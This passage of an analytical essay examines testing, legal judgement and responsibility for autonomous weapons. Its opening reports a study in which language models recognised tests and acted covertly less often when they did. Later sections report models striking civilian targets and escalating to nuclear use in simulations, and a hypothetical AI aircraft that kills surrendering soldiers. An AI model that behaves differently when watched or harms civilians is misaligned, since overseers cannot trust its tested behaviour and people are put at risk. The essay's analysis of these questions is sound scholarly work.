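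In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a joint study of this possibility. They gave language models simulated tasks in which a model could pursue a goal covertly, for example by withholding relevant information, and examined the reasoning that the models wrote out before acting. Some of that reasoning identified the task as a likely test. The researchers found evidence that this affected the models' behaviour, with covert actions less common when the reasoning treated the task as a test.

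The study tested language models on text in artificial settings, some of which the researchers had designed to provoke covert behaviour, and it did not measure how often military systems behave this way. A small recognition program on a drone is unlikely to have this problem, because it only compares camera images with categories. The finding is more relevant to the planning systems that Horowitz placed at the top of his scale, particularly if a ministry builds them on the same kind of language model.

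For such a system, more trials might not help. The rule of three assumes that an error is as likely in a trial as in use. If the system behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, 30,000 trials without an error support a bound of 0.01% on its error rate in tests, but no bound on its error rate in war. Testers can try to remove the signs, for instance by running the system during real operations without letting it give orders and comparing its plans with those of the staff. But a capable model may still detect that nobody is carrying out its plans.

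Soldiers also behave better when an inspector is watching. Officers allow for this because they know a lot about why soldiers misbehave, and because they can learn from comrades, prisoners and local people how a unit behaves when no inspector is present. Armies have far less experience with language models. Continued monitoring would help build that experience, provided the monitors can see what the system does in the field and the system cannot easily detect when they are watching.

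### Opaque soldiers and opaque machines

Wood argues, against some critics, that an opaque AI system need not be unpredictable. He points out that nobody can inspect a soldier's brain to find out what the soldier will do under fire, and that handlers can still rely on combat assault dogs if they keep in mind that a dog may always do something unexpected. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a more critical position. They want standards for AI weapons to prioritize performance under realistic conditions over explanations of how a model reaches its answers, since there is no agreed way to measure the quality of the explanations.

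Opacity alone is therefore not a good objection, but an army has better grounds for relying on dogs than on a newly updated recognition program. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years and know fairly well what frightens or distracts them. A handler usually stays close by, and if one dog bites the wrong person, that does not mean 10,000 others will do the same that day. The program has none of these advantages, though it could gain some through long, carefully monitored use.

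Monitoring is harder for weapons than for most products. A loitering munition destroys itself and its camera when it strikes, jamming may cut off its last images, and the army may not control the ground where the bodies lie. If investigators find only half the civilians killed by mistake, the recorded error rate will be half the true one. An army that wants to rely on its combat record therefore has to look for its failures, by sending drones to film the site afterwards or taking local reports seriously.

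An army can compensate for most weaknesses in testing. It can assume a higher error rate to allow for an inexperienced crew, a small number of trials or a known change in viewing angle, and it can launch fewer weapons at a time to limit the effect of a shared flaw. If r2 is still below r1 after generous allowances, the risk argument still holds. But no allowance is large enough to be safe if the enemy can choose the conditions, if nobody knows how far a new place differs from the tested ones, or if the system behaves differently in tests. In these cases the trials give no usable estimate of r2, so an army cannot use them to claim that the weapon makes civilians safer.

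A military may still be able to limit the harm without knowing the weapon's error rate. Wood gives the example of an autonomous system that clears an enemy trench and can operate only there, for a short time. A commander who could lawfully shell the whole trench does not need accurate recognition software to protect civilians, because there are none within the system's reach. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are a harder case. Restricting the type of target can also help. A weapon that attacks only large warships in a closed area of sea has far fewer opportunities to kill a civilian than one that attacks individual people.

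The same reasoning can cover areas that are not quite empty. If at most six civilians remain in an area and the weapons cannot leave it, the weapons can kill at most six civilians, however badly the software performs. The commander can then compare that worst case with the alternatives and with the value of the target. But the limit has to be more dependable than the software it constrains. Carrying only five minutes' worth of fuel reliably limits how long a drone can fly, but a boundary that exists only in its navigation program may fail when an enemy sends false satellite signals.

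## Attack decisions that need judgement and not only recognition

A tester who shows a drone 300 vehicles knows which are tanks and can count the drone's mistakes. Attackers also have to answer legal questions for which there is no agreed set of correct answers. A machine may correctly identify a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, or an enemy gun with a family living next to it. The attacker must then judge whether the attack would still be lawful, and competent commanders sometimes disagree about that.

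### Scoring a machine when officers disagree

Suppose ten experienced officers each review 100 possible attacks and say whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They all agree on 70 of the attacks but disagree among themselves on the other 30. Two machines then review the same attacks. Both match the officers on the 70 clear cases, but the first rejects all 30 disputed attacks and the second approves them all.

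The reasonable-commander test allows a range of decisions in close cases, so a tester might count only departures from a unanimous view. Both machines then have an error rate of zero. The tester might instead treat the majority's view as correct. If the majority would approve 20 of the 30 disputed attacks, the first machine has an error rate of 20% and the second 10%. Yet the second machine would carry out 30 attacks that the first would refuse, and would kill 30 more civilians if each of those attacks killed one.

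Recognition can also be hard, as when an image of a lorry is blurred, but someone can inspect the lorry afterwards to check what it was. An investigator can count the dead after an attack, but cannot determine by inspection whether the attacker should have considered that number excessive.

### Surrender and direct participation

Critics often say that a machine cannot recognise surrender because it cannot understand a soldier's intentions. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), replies that the law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, whatever he is privately thinking. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I lists the usual signs: soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, aircraft waggle their wings, and ships cease fire and lower their flags. Heller thinks recognising these signs is much like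 recognising a uniform.

Sparrow objects that the signs of surrender vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising a surrender means recognising an intention. He adds that a machine would have to detect a feigned surrender. Heller answers that feigned surrenders have fooled people for centuries. Like Arkin, he thinks a machine could hold its fire for longer than a soldier.

Heller is right that recognising a surrender doesn't require reading the soldier's mind, but it does require interpreting what he does. The protocol also protects anyone the attacker should, in the circumstances, recognise as out of the fight. A soldier with a shattered arm may drop his rifle and shout without raising his hands. Software trained on raised hands and white flags could miss him, and a test that used only textbook surrenders would not reveal the problem. People who knew the facts would usually agree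 about whether a soldier was surrendering, so testers could measure a machine's error rate if they included enough awkward cases.

Direct participation in hostilities is harder. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Red Cross guidance defines this by specific hostile acts, such as shooting, marking targets or delivering ammunition to soldiers at the front, and by the purpose of the act rather than the person's state of mind. Heller concludes that a machine can often recognise direct participation from behaviour alone. But under the guidance, a driver who takes ammunition from a factory to a port is too far removed from the fighting to count. The crates look the same in both cases, so a machine would need information about each driver's destination to tell the two apart.

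Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller first treats this as a matter of recognising the guns, and cites a commercial detector that identified some weapon types with nearly 95% certainty. He also cites a program that sorted photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into 1,000 categories with 94.78% accuracy. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well a machine would recognise objects on a battlefield, because the accuracy of Shaya's network fell so far when the background changed. Heller suggests that if the toys look real, a machine could still translate what the mother shouts. He concedes that if her words are no help, a person would be better than a machine at recognising the children's behaviour as play.

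### A gun beside an occupied house

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a valley for enemy artillery, and it finds a gun beside an occupied farmhouse. The gun is a military objective and may be easy to recognise. Heller lists three further assessments that proportionality requires: the military advantage, the expected civilian harm, and whether that harm is excessive in relation to the advantage. The commander can settle some of the inputs to these assessments before launch, but most of the inputs can change while the drone is in the air.

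| Input | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the gun | The commander knows which troops it threatens | The troops may leave, or the gun may run out of shells |
| People in the house | The commander can estimate how many live there | The family may flee, or neighbours may come to shelter |
| Warhead | The commander chooses its size | It stays the same, unless the drone carries several |
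| Alternatives | The commander knows what other weapons are available | The gun may move away from the house |
| Acceptable harm | The commander can set a limit | The reasons for the limit may no longer apply |

Suppose four people are in the house. A large warhead would give each of them a 30% chance of dying, or 1.2 expected deaths in total. A small one would give each a 5% chance, or 0.2 expected deaths. If either would destroy the gun, the duty to take precautions favours the small one. The gun is shelling a road that the commander's troops are using to withdraw, and he decides that destroying it would justify at most 0.5 expected civilian deaths. A programmer needs such a figure, although the law doesn't set one.

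Twenty minutes later, eight neighbours join the family. The expected number of deaths rises to 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, and a drone that can count the people will hold its fire. The count has a correct answer, although it may be difficult to find because a camera cannot see through the roof.

If instead nobody joins the family but the last of the troops leave the road, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2. The drone therefore attacks, although the main reason for accepting any civilian deaths has gone. To avoid this, the drone would need information about how the battle was going and in what ways the gun still mattered.

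Heller accepts that this is a difficulty. Militaries already have methods for estimating civilian harm that programmers could build into a weapon. But he cites Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, for the view that machines are unlikely to assess military advantage robustly in the near future. Another scholar, Elliot Winter, suggests measuring the advantage in lives saved and comparing it with the civilian lives lost. Heller doubts that this is always possible, for example when an attack on one tank and its four soldiers would also destroy vital civilian infrastructure. Even when lives are at stake on both sides, Winter's method needs a rate for weighing soldiers against civilians, and that rate is part of what commanders disagree about.

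Heller thinks machines could nevertheless make some proportionality assessments. His example is an attack on someone as important as Osama bin Laden, where only massive civilian harm would be excessive. The machine's task is easier here because a person has already judged how much the target matters. He also expects precise weapons to kill fewer bystanders, which would leave fewer difficult cases. That is a good reason to use a precise drone, but a human operator could still approve its strikes.

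The duty to cancel or suspend an attack also applies if the attack would become disproportionate. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, says that a targeter must keep applying the law until the attack is launched, and that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack on evidence from their own sensors or from outside. For a drone that loiters, it matters whether the attack begins at take-off or when the drone dives. If it begins at take-off, the commander's judgement may have to remain sound for hours. The dive seems to fit the duty's purpose better, because until then a person or the weapon itself could still cancel the attack and spare civilians.

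### Who has to be reasonable

When a mine kills someone, a court judges whether the person who laid it acted reasonably and does not judge the fuse. Similarly, for the drone with a fixed limit of 0.5 expected deaths, a court can examine the commander's choice of limit and his decision to send the drone into that valley.

This becomes harder if the software sets the limit itself by comparing reports about the battle with its estimate of who is in the house. A court could still examine only the decision to send the drone. The commander would then have acted lawfully if he had good evidence that the software would rarely approve an unreasonable attack. Or the court could examine each attack and ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have approved it. Suppose trials show that about ten of every 1,000 attacks will be clearly disproportionate. A court that examines only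 the decision to send the drone might find all 1,000 lawful, but a court that examines each attack would find about ten violations.

Comparing the software with a human subordinate supports examining each attack. If a captain orders a clearly disproportionate strike, his state has broken the law even if the general who appointed him had good reason to trust him. Replacing the captain with software should not give the family in the farmhouse less protection. The state should therefore be responsible for each attack, while the commander is personally at fault only if sending the drone was unreasonable.

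Under this approach, we judge the software's output without assuming that it understands anything. Jensen quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the reasonable-commander standard is not intrinsically tied to human commanders and could be adapted to machines. A court would still have to decide what information was available to the machine. We might excuse a tired officer for missing a child who appears in one video frame out of 10,000, but it is less clear that we should excuse software that processed every frame.

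### Whether Article 57 requires a human analyst

Jensen argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis without requiring a person to perform it. The article's text does not mention human judgement, and Jensen thinks machines may eventually carry out the analysis as well as people do, or better. He would hold machines to the "best application possible" of the law rather than the best that people can achieve.

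The Red Cross disagrees. It holds that the rules require the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make judgements about the particular context, and that any AI system must leave combatants able to make them. States are divided. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany think the law requires some human control over the selection of targets. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

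Much of the dispute concerns the article's opening words, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the 1970s negotiations, Switzerland objected that the phrase could give junior officers too much responsibility. Most delegations wanted it to cover every level of command, including junior officers in close combat. Jensen infers that the duty also falls on commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle, so they remain accountable even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

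He supports this with an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot receives a target that a team including a lawyer has already reviewed. Bad weather hides the target, and the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. The pilot neither gathers intelligence about the target nor analyses the law, so the lawfulness of the attack depends on other people having done that work.

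The example is good evidence that the person releasing the weapon need not make every legal judgement. It gives weaker support to Jensen's broader claim, because people still made the judgement about that particular target. If a drone itself finds a gun beside a farmhouse and attacks it, no team has reviewed that target. The negotiators' debate about junior officers also suggests that they assumed the decision-makers would be human, although this doesn't show that they meant to forbid anything else.

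Jensen's conclusion is also conditional. He accepts that present technology cannot exercise human-like judgement and says that states may not use an autonomous weapon that cannot apply the rules. His argument therefore removes a general legal objection but does not show that any particular machine is lawful. Heller goes further, claiming that if an autonomous weapon could minimise civilian casualties better than soldiers, Article 57 would require a state to use it. That would follow only if the weapon were a feasible choice and the state had good evidence about its performance.

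### Written rules and learned examples

Early proposals for lawful robots relied on written rules. In a 2009 book, Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack before a robot could fire. Programmers would translate the laws of war into prohibitions and a mission's orders into obligations. The governor would block any attack that broke a prohibition or that no obligation required. If an attack passed, the governor would look for a weapon and firing position that reduced civilian harm. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype in a simulation, in which it stopped a drone from attacking enemy fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

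This method suits a protected cemetery, whose boundaries a programmer can mark on a map, but not proportionality, because someone still has to tell the governor how much harm a given military advantage would justify. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman 2024) explains the difference by comparing how general rules are. A computer instruction can specify an exact condition and response, whereas "treat people with respect" covers countless situations without listing them. Schieman places most laws somewhere in between. MacIntosh (2016) similarly distinguishes the view that law consists of unambiguous rules, whose application is never controversial, from a view incompatible with this one. The rule protecting the cemetery comes close to fitting the first view, but the ban on excessive harm clearly does not.

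Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, turn this difficulty into an objection of principle:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if programmers can write moral judgement down as rules.
2. Nobody can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

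Purves and colleagues support the second premise with the philosopher John McDowell's argument that, however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. For example, the commander could add an exception to his limit of 0.5 expected deaths for when the troops have left the road, but he would then need others for a ceasefire, for a gun that has started shelling a town, and so on. Other philosophers argue that people need judgement even to apply the rules they have. Purves and colleagues think their conclusion, if true, would hold for every future machine, because it does not depend on the present state of AI.

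The post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, replies that the first premise overlooks machine learning. A programmer need not list moral principles if a system can infer its own from many sample cases. The post also mentions copying a human brain in a computer, though that remains speculative. It concludes that the argument rests on claims about morality and machines that are too uncertain to justify a ban.

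The reply succeeds against the first premise as stated. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a cat either, yet neural networks recognise cats well. But they learn from pictures that people have labelled, and almost everyone agrees on the labels. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that comparable labels could exist for proportionality. The law uses vague terms partly to leave room for context and expert judgement, but a learning system needs a precise label for each example.

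An army could train the system on thousands of hypothetical attacks labelled by officers, or on records of attacks that commanders approved. The system would learn what those officers tend to approve, including their mistakes. If they habitually underestimated how many people live in farmhouses, the system could do the same. It might also handle an unfamiliar case badly. Learning from examples avoids having to write complete rules, but the army would still need to choose whose judgement the system should copy and how to check the system in cases nobody had labelled.

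Purves and colleagues accept that a machine might make fewer factual and practical mistakes than a soldier. They also object that it could not act for the right reasons. This objection is separate from the claim that it would choose the wrong attacks.

### The soldier in the comparison

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and stays calm. He returns to the example of the children with toy guns and makes the soldier a frightened recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. To spare the children, the soldier must read the mother's expression correctly, recognise that the boys are playing, infer that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon in time. Heller thinks this soldier would very likely make a serious mistake.

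Heller cites dozens of studies of how people decide under such conditions. In one, American military cadets saw a face and then a brief image of a man holding either a gun or a harmless object. They more often mistook tools for guns after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, highly anxious police officers gave nearly twice as many wrong responses when deciding whether to shoot, an error rate of almost 20%. In a third, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody could positively identify as combatants.

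When trained naval officers assessed approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios, they favoured evidence that supported their conclusions and ignored how common different kinds of aircraft were. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. Heller also cites military research which found that warnings about bias and training in better reasoning had little reliable effect, especially on quick decisions in complex situations.

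These studies are good evidence that soldiers make many mistakes, but few tested a machine on the same task. Most concern recognition and split-second choices, where an error rate is easiest to define. They provide less evidence about whether an officer with an hour to think would misjudge the value of a gun beside a farmhouse. Heller's real cases are more relevant to that kind of decision. In 2021, American forces in Kabul expected a suicide attack in a particular make and model of car, discounted signs that they were watching the wrong one, and killed ten civilians, including seven children. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

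Heller argues that people who supervise drones have problems of their own, even if they avoid those of the frightened recruit. People tend to trust a computer's recommendations too much, and neither expertise nor warnings reliably prevent this. They may also trust a system too little after it has made mistakes, and they are bad at watching a screen for hours and then reacting quickly. These findings are a serious objection to treating a supervisor's approval as proof of careful judgement. They don't establish that removing the supervisor makes civilians safer, because even an unreliable supervisor may catch some mistakes.

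Schieman credits soldiers with the ability to understand what the laws of war require, and writes that, with rare exceptions, even those who break these laws have it. This matters in unfamiliar situations, where a soldier can recognise, for example, that an order no longer makes sense after the troops have left the road. But this understanding does not help civilians if the soldier is too angry or exhausted to use it. Heller says there is no reason to believe that soldiers judge proportionality better than machines, because the standard is so ambiguous. The same ambiguity makes it hard to show that machines judge it as well as soldiers.

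### Language models in simulated wars

Large language models can discuss a legal situation, so researchers can now test something closer to judgement than Arkin's governor allowed. The easiest test is whether a model refuses a plainly unlawful request. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado ran this test on eight models in *From Rogue to Safe AI* (2025). Most refused requests that explicitly violated the law of armed conflict, though some explained their refusals more clearly than others. Those requests resemble the 70 cases on which all ten officers agree.

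In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 act as military decision-makers and choose targets in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also chose more harmful targets as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

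The results suggest that whether a model refuses openly unlawful requests is weak evidence of how it will choose targets over a long conflict. But the study tested three general-purpose models, all now old, in artificial scenarios. It also compared the models with one another rather than with human officers, so it cannot show whether officers would have chosen better.

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models, including GPT-5.2, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games. This is worrying evidence about software that might advise on strategy, but a model may escalate more readily in a fictional war than in a real one. The games also did not test judgements about particular targets. To compare models directly with soldiers, researchers would have to give officers and models the same case files and time limits,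 and decide beforehand how to score the attacks on which the officers disagreed.

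## Is there a level of cognition at which the machine makes the decision?

A court can ask whether an attack was reasonable without assuming that the software understood anything. Some philosophers think the software also matters, because a sufficiently sophisticated machine might make its own choice of target, as a soldier does. The person who launched it might then not have made that choice, and might not be answerable for it. Writers on autonomous weapons have described at least four thresholds at which a machine could be making the decision, and the same weapon can meet one but not another.

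### Four candidate thresholds

The least demanding threshold comes from Sparrow's 2016 article on robots and respect, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify possible targets and choose among them without human oversight, and that is complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack, and why, "even when it is functioning perfectly". He meant this as a rough way to separate systems like Phalanx from weapons whose behaviour we would struggle to explain without adopting "an intentional stance".

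The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs, aims and reasons to it. Someone playing against a chess program may expect it to move its queen because it "sees" a threat and "wants" to keep the piece. The prediction can be good even if the player knows nothing about the program's code. Dennett claims only that we can predict the program's moves by talking as if it had beliefs, not that it really has them.

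Sparrow's definition depends mostly on the words "and why", because a definition based only on uncertainty about the victim would include mines. A soldier who lays a mine cannot say who will set it off, but knows exactly why it will explode.

Simpson and Müller place the threshold at a system's ability to choose its own ends. Below that level, a machine may do something equivalent to weighing reasons, but its programmers have set its ends and it cannot revise them. Simpson and Müller offer this as a conjecture about when engineers and operators lose the control they need to be responsible for what a system does, and say their argument would hold even if the conjecture were wrong.

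In *The Combatant's Stance*, Ohlin (2016) adapts Alan Turing's test, in which a computer passes if a person exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a human being. A weapon passes Ohlin's version if enemy soldiers have to attribute beliefs and desires to it to predict and defeat it, as they do with human opponents. It does not have to look human. In the fullest case, they could understand its behaviour only by also assuming that it had accepted rules of war, such as attacking only military targets. Ohlin calls this way of treating an opponent the combatant's stance, and says it leaves open whether the machine is conscious or morally responsible.

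Full moral agency is the most demanding threshold. Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) describes a fully autonomous agent as one whose actions originate in it and reflect ends that it has, in some sense, chosen. Such an agent is responsible for what it does, and others can fairly punish it. Bellaby's *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) distinguishes acting autonomously, which means following a framework set by the machine's makers without anyone overseeing each step, from having autonomy, which includes the ability to reflect on instructions and reject them.

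### Seven cases

The thresholds are easier to compare using particular cases. Suppose the trained dog is a combat assault dog, the child soldier is ten years old and has a rifle, and the drone uses learned image recognition to search an area for vehicles. The language-model agent has orders to stop supplies from reaching an enemy town and can make plans and direct other weapons. The last machine can think, feel and choose as well as any person.

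| Case | Uncertain reasons | Can revise its ends | Enemy must read it as a combatant | Full moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | No | No | No | No |
| Harpy | No | No | No | No |
| Trained dog | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Child soldier | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Drone with learned recognition | Arguably | No | Probably not | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Disputed | Possibly | No good evidence |
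| Machine equal to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mine and Harpy fail every test. A radar crew that knows how Harpy works can switch off its radar without attributing beliefs to the weapon. The dog is a less clear case because its handler may explain a sudden lunge by saying it was frightened, and it has desires that no trainer gave it, though it cannot reflect on whether they are worth having. Enemy soldiers will attribute fear and aggression to the dog, but not a commitment to the laws of war.

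The drone may be harder to explain than the dog, but it has no ends of its own to revise. If it attacks a tractor, an engineer might explain the attack better by saying that the image resembled certain training examples than by saying that the drone "believed" the tractor was a missile launcher. Sparrow suggests that weapons whose behaviour depends mainly on machine learning are perhaps the clearest examples of his category, so he would probably include the drone. But even if we can't explain a classification, it doesn't follow that we have to explain it by reasons.

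The answer for the language-model agent depends on what counts as an end. The agent might decide that destroying a bridge nobody had mentioned is the best way to stop the supplies. It passes Simpson and Müller's test if choosing the bridge counts as choosing an end, but probably fails if it must give up its orders and pursue something else. Their brief conjecture does not distinguish the two, although every competent subordinate chooses intermediate goals.

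Ohlin's test can also conflict with the others. A machine with fixed goals and very good tactics might fight so much like an infantry platoon that its opponents had to treat it as one. A machine equal to a person might refuse to fight, leaving its opponents with no combatant to interpret.

These conflicts arise partly because Sparrow's and Ohlin's tests depend on who is watching. A conscript may be unable to explain a drone's behaviour without mentioning its reasons, while the engineer who built it can. If needing to mention the drone's reasons made the decision its own, the drone would be making the decision from the conscript's point of view but not from the engineer's, and would stop making it from the conscript's once he learned how the drone worked. This is a strange way to settle who made a decision, but less strange as practical advice about how to fight a machine, which is mainly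 what Ohlin offers.

### Sparrow's trilemma

Whether the machine makes the decision matters most if it changes who is responsible. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not mistaken the target or its orders. It knows what it is doing and has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that killing them would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whom prosecutors could charge instead and finds a problem with each answer.

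- **The designer.** Negligent designers are to blame, but the designers may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.
- **The commander.** An officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the same applies to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer for it.
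- **The machine.** To punish a machine we would have to be able to make it suffer, in a way that would lead us to pity it and to feel we had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Destroying it or cutting off its power might satisfy our desire for revenge without being punishment.

The result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concludes that using such machines would be unethical. An army could avoid the gap by always blaming the commander, but that would be unfair to the commander.

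The gap opens when a machine is too independent for its actions to be its commander's but is not a full moral agent. Sparrow describes this middle region as fuzzy at both ends. He did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached it, and compared them to other long-range weapons. He also warned that having a person approve each attack may not be enough. For example, a fighter pilot who relies on AI to label the aircraft on his display may be unable to check the labels on which he bases his decision.

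Sparrow's example is less clear than it looks. One reason he suggests for the machine killing the prisoners is revenge for robot comrades that the enemy destroyed. It is hard to imagine a machine that wants revenge but cannot suffer, and if it can suffer, it may be a suitable subject for punishment after all. If it instead killed the prisoners because guarding them took too many resources, the killing looks much more like a design failure, since someone built a machine that could weigh prisoners' lives against those resources and let it act on the result.

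### Child soldiers and learner drivers

Sparrow supports the idea of a middle region by comparing such machines with child soldiers. Children make real choices, but they do not fully understand the moral significance of killing and so are not fully responsible for it. The adults who send them into battle do not control those choices. Sparrow adds that unreliability is not the whole difficulty, since a child assassin might kill a particular person more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height.

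Simpson and Müller accept that children can create a responsibility gap in ordinary life. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in England abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen it, Simpson and Müller say, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But they think war is different, because someone arms the killer. The Lord's Resistance Army has abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings those children have carried out, and so are his lieutenants who took part and were old enough to be responsible.

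Kony's aims were criminal, so they add an example of an innocent activity, learning to drive. Giving a learner the keys and leaving her to drive alone is negligent. If she hits a pedestrian, her being nearly competent does not excuse the person who gave her the keys. They argue that whoever arms a nearly autonomous robot, usually including senior officers and politicians, is likewise responsible for its unjust killings.

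The reply works well if an army deploys a machine that it knows, or should know, is not yet competent. It also works for assault dogs. A dog acts on its own desires and may surprise everyone, but when it mauls a prisoner, we still think someone can be responsible, and we ask whether the handler should have brought it. So a machine does not create a responsibility gap just by passing Sparrow's 2016 test.

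The learner-driver analogy is weaker once the learner passes her test. She is then responsible for her own driving, so the instructor no longer has to be. If a machine passes an equally demanding test and later kills prisoners, it cannot take over responsibility as she does. The army was not negligent in trusting the machine, because it had good evidence for doing so. Simpson and Müller could say that the army is still responsible without being to blame, which is the blameworthiness gap they accept for malfunctions. But Sparrow's machine, unlike a bridge that fails, acted for a reason when it killed the prisoners, and the two sides disagree about whether that difference matters.

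The child-soldier analogy also gets some of its force from the harm to the children. Kony would have done something terrible even if they had never fired a shot, and Simpson and Müller acknowledge that there are many other reasons not to arm children. A machine that cannot suffer is not harmed in this way. To see what the analogy shows about responsibility alone, we would have to imagine an adult who arms children without harming them. That adult still seems responsible for the deaths they cause, though perhaps less obviously if a child killed someone in a way nobody could have expected.

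Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. This partly answers the complaint that punishing the commander is unfair, since a general who volunteers can fairly lose her post. The victims' families would also know who had to answer to them. But agreeing in advance cannot make someone guilty of a choice she neither made nor could have foreseen. The agreement might also become a formality if every general had to sign one before a deployment.

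### Several people can be responsible for one killing

Sparrow assumes that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for the action. Ohlin describes how criminal law moved away from a similar assumption. Under the older rule, a man who used a small child or an insane person to commit a murder could count as the murderer, because the person he used was an innocent instrument, much like a gun. The rule did not apply if the person he used was also guilty.

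The requirement that the person used as an instrument be innocent would have been a problem in the case of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to their deaths through a large bureaucracy. His subordinates were also guilty, but an Israeli court convicted him nevertheless. German courts later dropped the requirement, and the statute of the International Criminal Court now allows a conviction for committing a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible".

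On this basis, Ohlin argues that a commander can be guilty of a war crime committed through an autonomous weapon whatever the machine's moral status. A court could try the officer who used the weapon without first deciding whether it was a person. This is a strong reply to the claim that a machine's agency automatically removes its commander's responsibility. Two people can each be fully responsible for the same murder, so counting the machine as an agent need not reduce the commander's responsibility.

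It doesn't resolve Sparrow's own case, though. Eichmann wanted his organisation to do what it did, whereas Sparrow's commander never wanted the prisoners killed. At most, the commander was reckless, meaning he knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Ohlin concedes that international criminal law deals badly with recklessness, because it has no adequate equivalent of manslaughter. A court might have to either convict the commander of a worse crime than he committed or acquit him. Legislators could correct this by creating a suitable offence, without needing a theory of machine agency.

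### The view that only people decide

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks it is incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but cannot be responsible for them. In his view, an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a social institution in physical form. Its software carries out procedures that many people designed and approved, and it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of clerks carries them out.

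Robillard applies this to the responsibility gap in a blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017). If the weapon is not an agent, the people behind it are responsible to the extent that they knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to and could have acted differently. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident, like any other unforeseeable equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible. He worries that talk of a gap encourages designers and officers to stop examining their own conduct.

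*What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly describes the machines as executors of targeting decisions that their programmers made. This is easy to accept for Harpy, which attacks a type of radar signal that someone chose. When a learned recognition program attacks a tractor, it is less obvious who made the decision, because nobody wrote a rule about tractors. People chose the training images, the threshold for a match and the area to search, and the attack resulted from those choices together.

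We can still say that people made the decision if we accept that a general decision can cover cases its makers never thought of. A legislature that sets a rule for pensions has decided thousands of applications without seeing any of them. But legislators can read their rule and work out most of what it implies, whereas the army may discover what its program implies only after an attack. A reader's comment on Robillard's post reflects the same practical worry. Even if somebody is always responsible in principle, so many people may each have contributed so little that investigators cannot say who is responsible.

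Robillard's strict choice between agent and institution is also hard to maintain. Sparrow points out that we often treat everything as either a thing or a fully responsible person, but that children don't fit this division. Robillard himself writes that a weapon with some autonomy of its own would bear responsibility "in direct proportion to the degree of the autonomy it possessed". If autonomy comes in degrees, there can be partial agents, and Robillard needs another reason to deny that they are a distinct category.

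His more limited conclusion is better supported. Investigators can ask what the designers and commanders knew without first finding a threshold. In Sparrow's example, they would start with why the machine could treat surrendering soldiers as targets, who tested it and who sent it there. They might conclude that everyone had taken reasonable care, but they could not know that before investigating.

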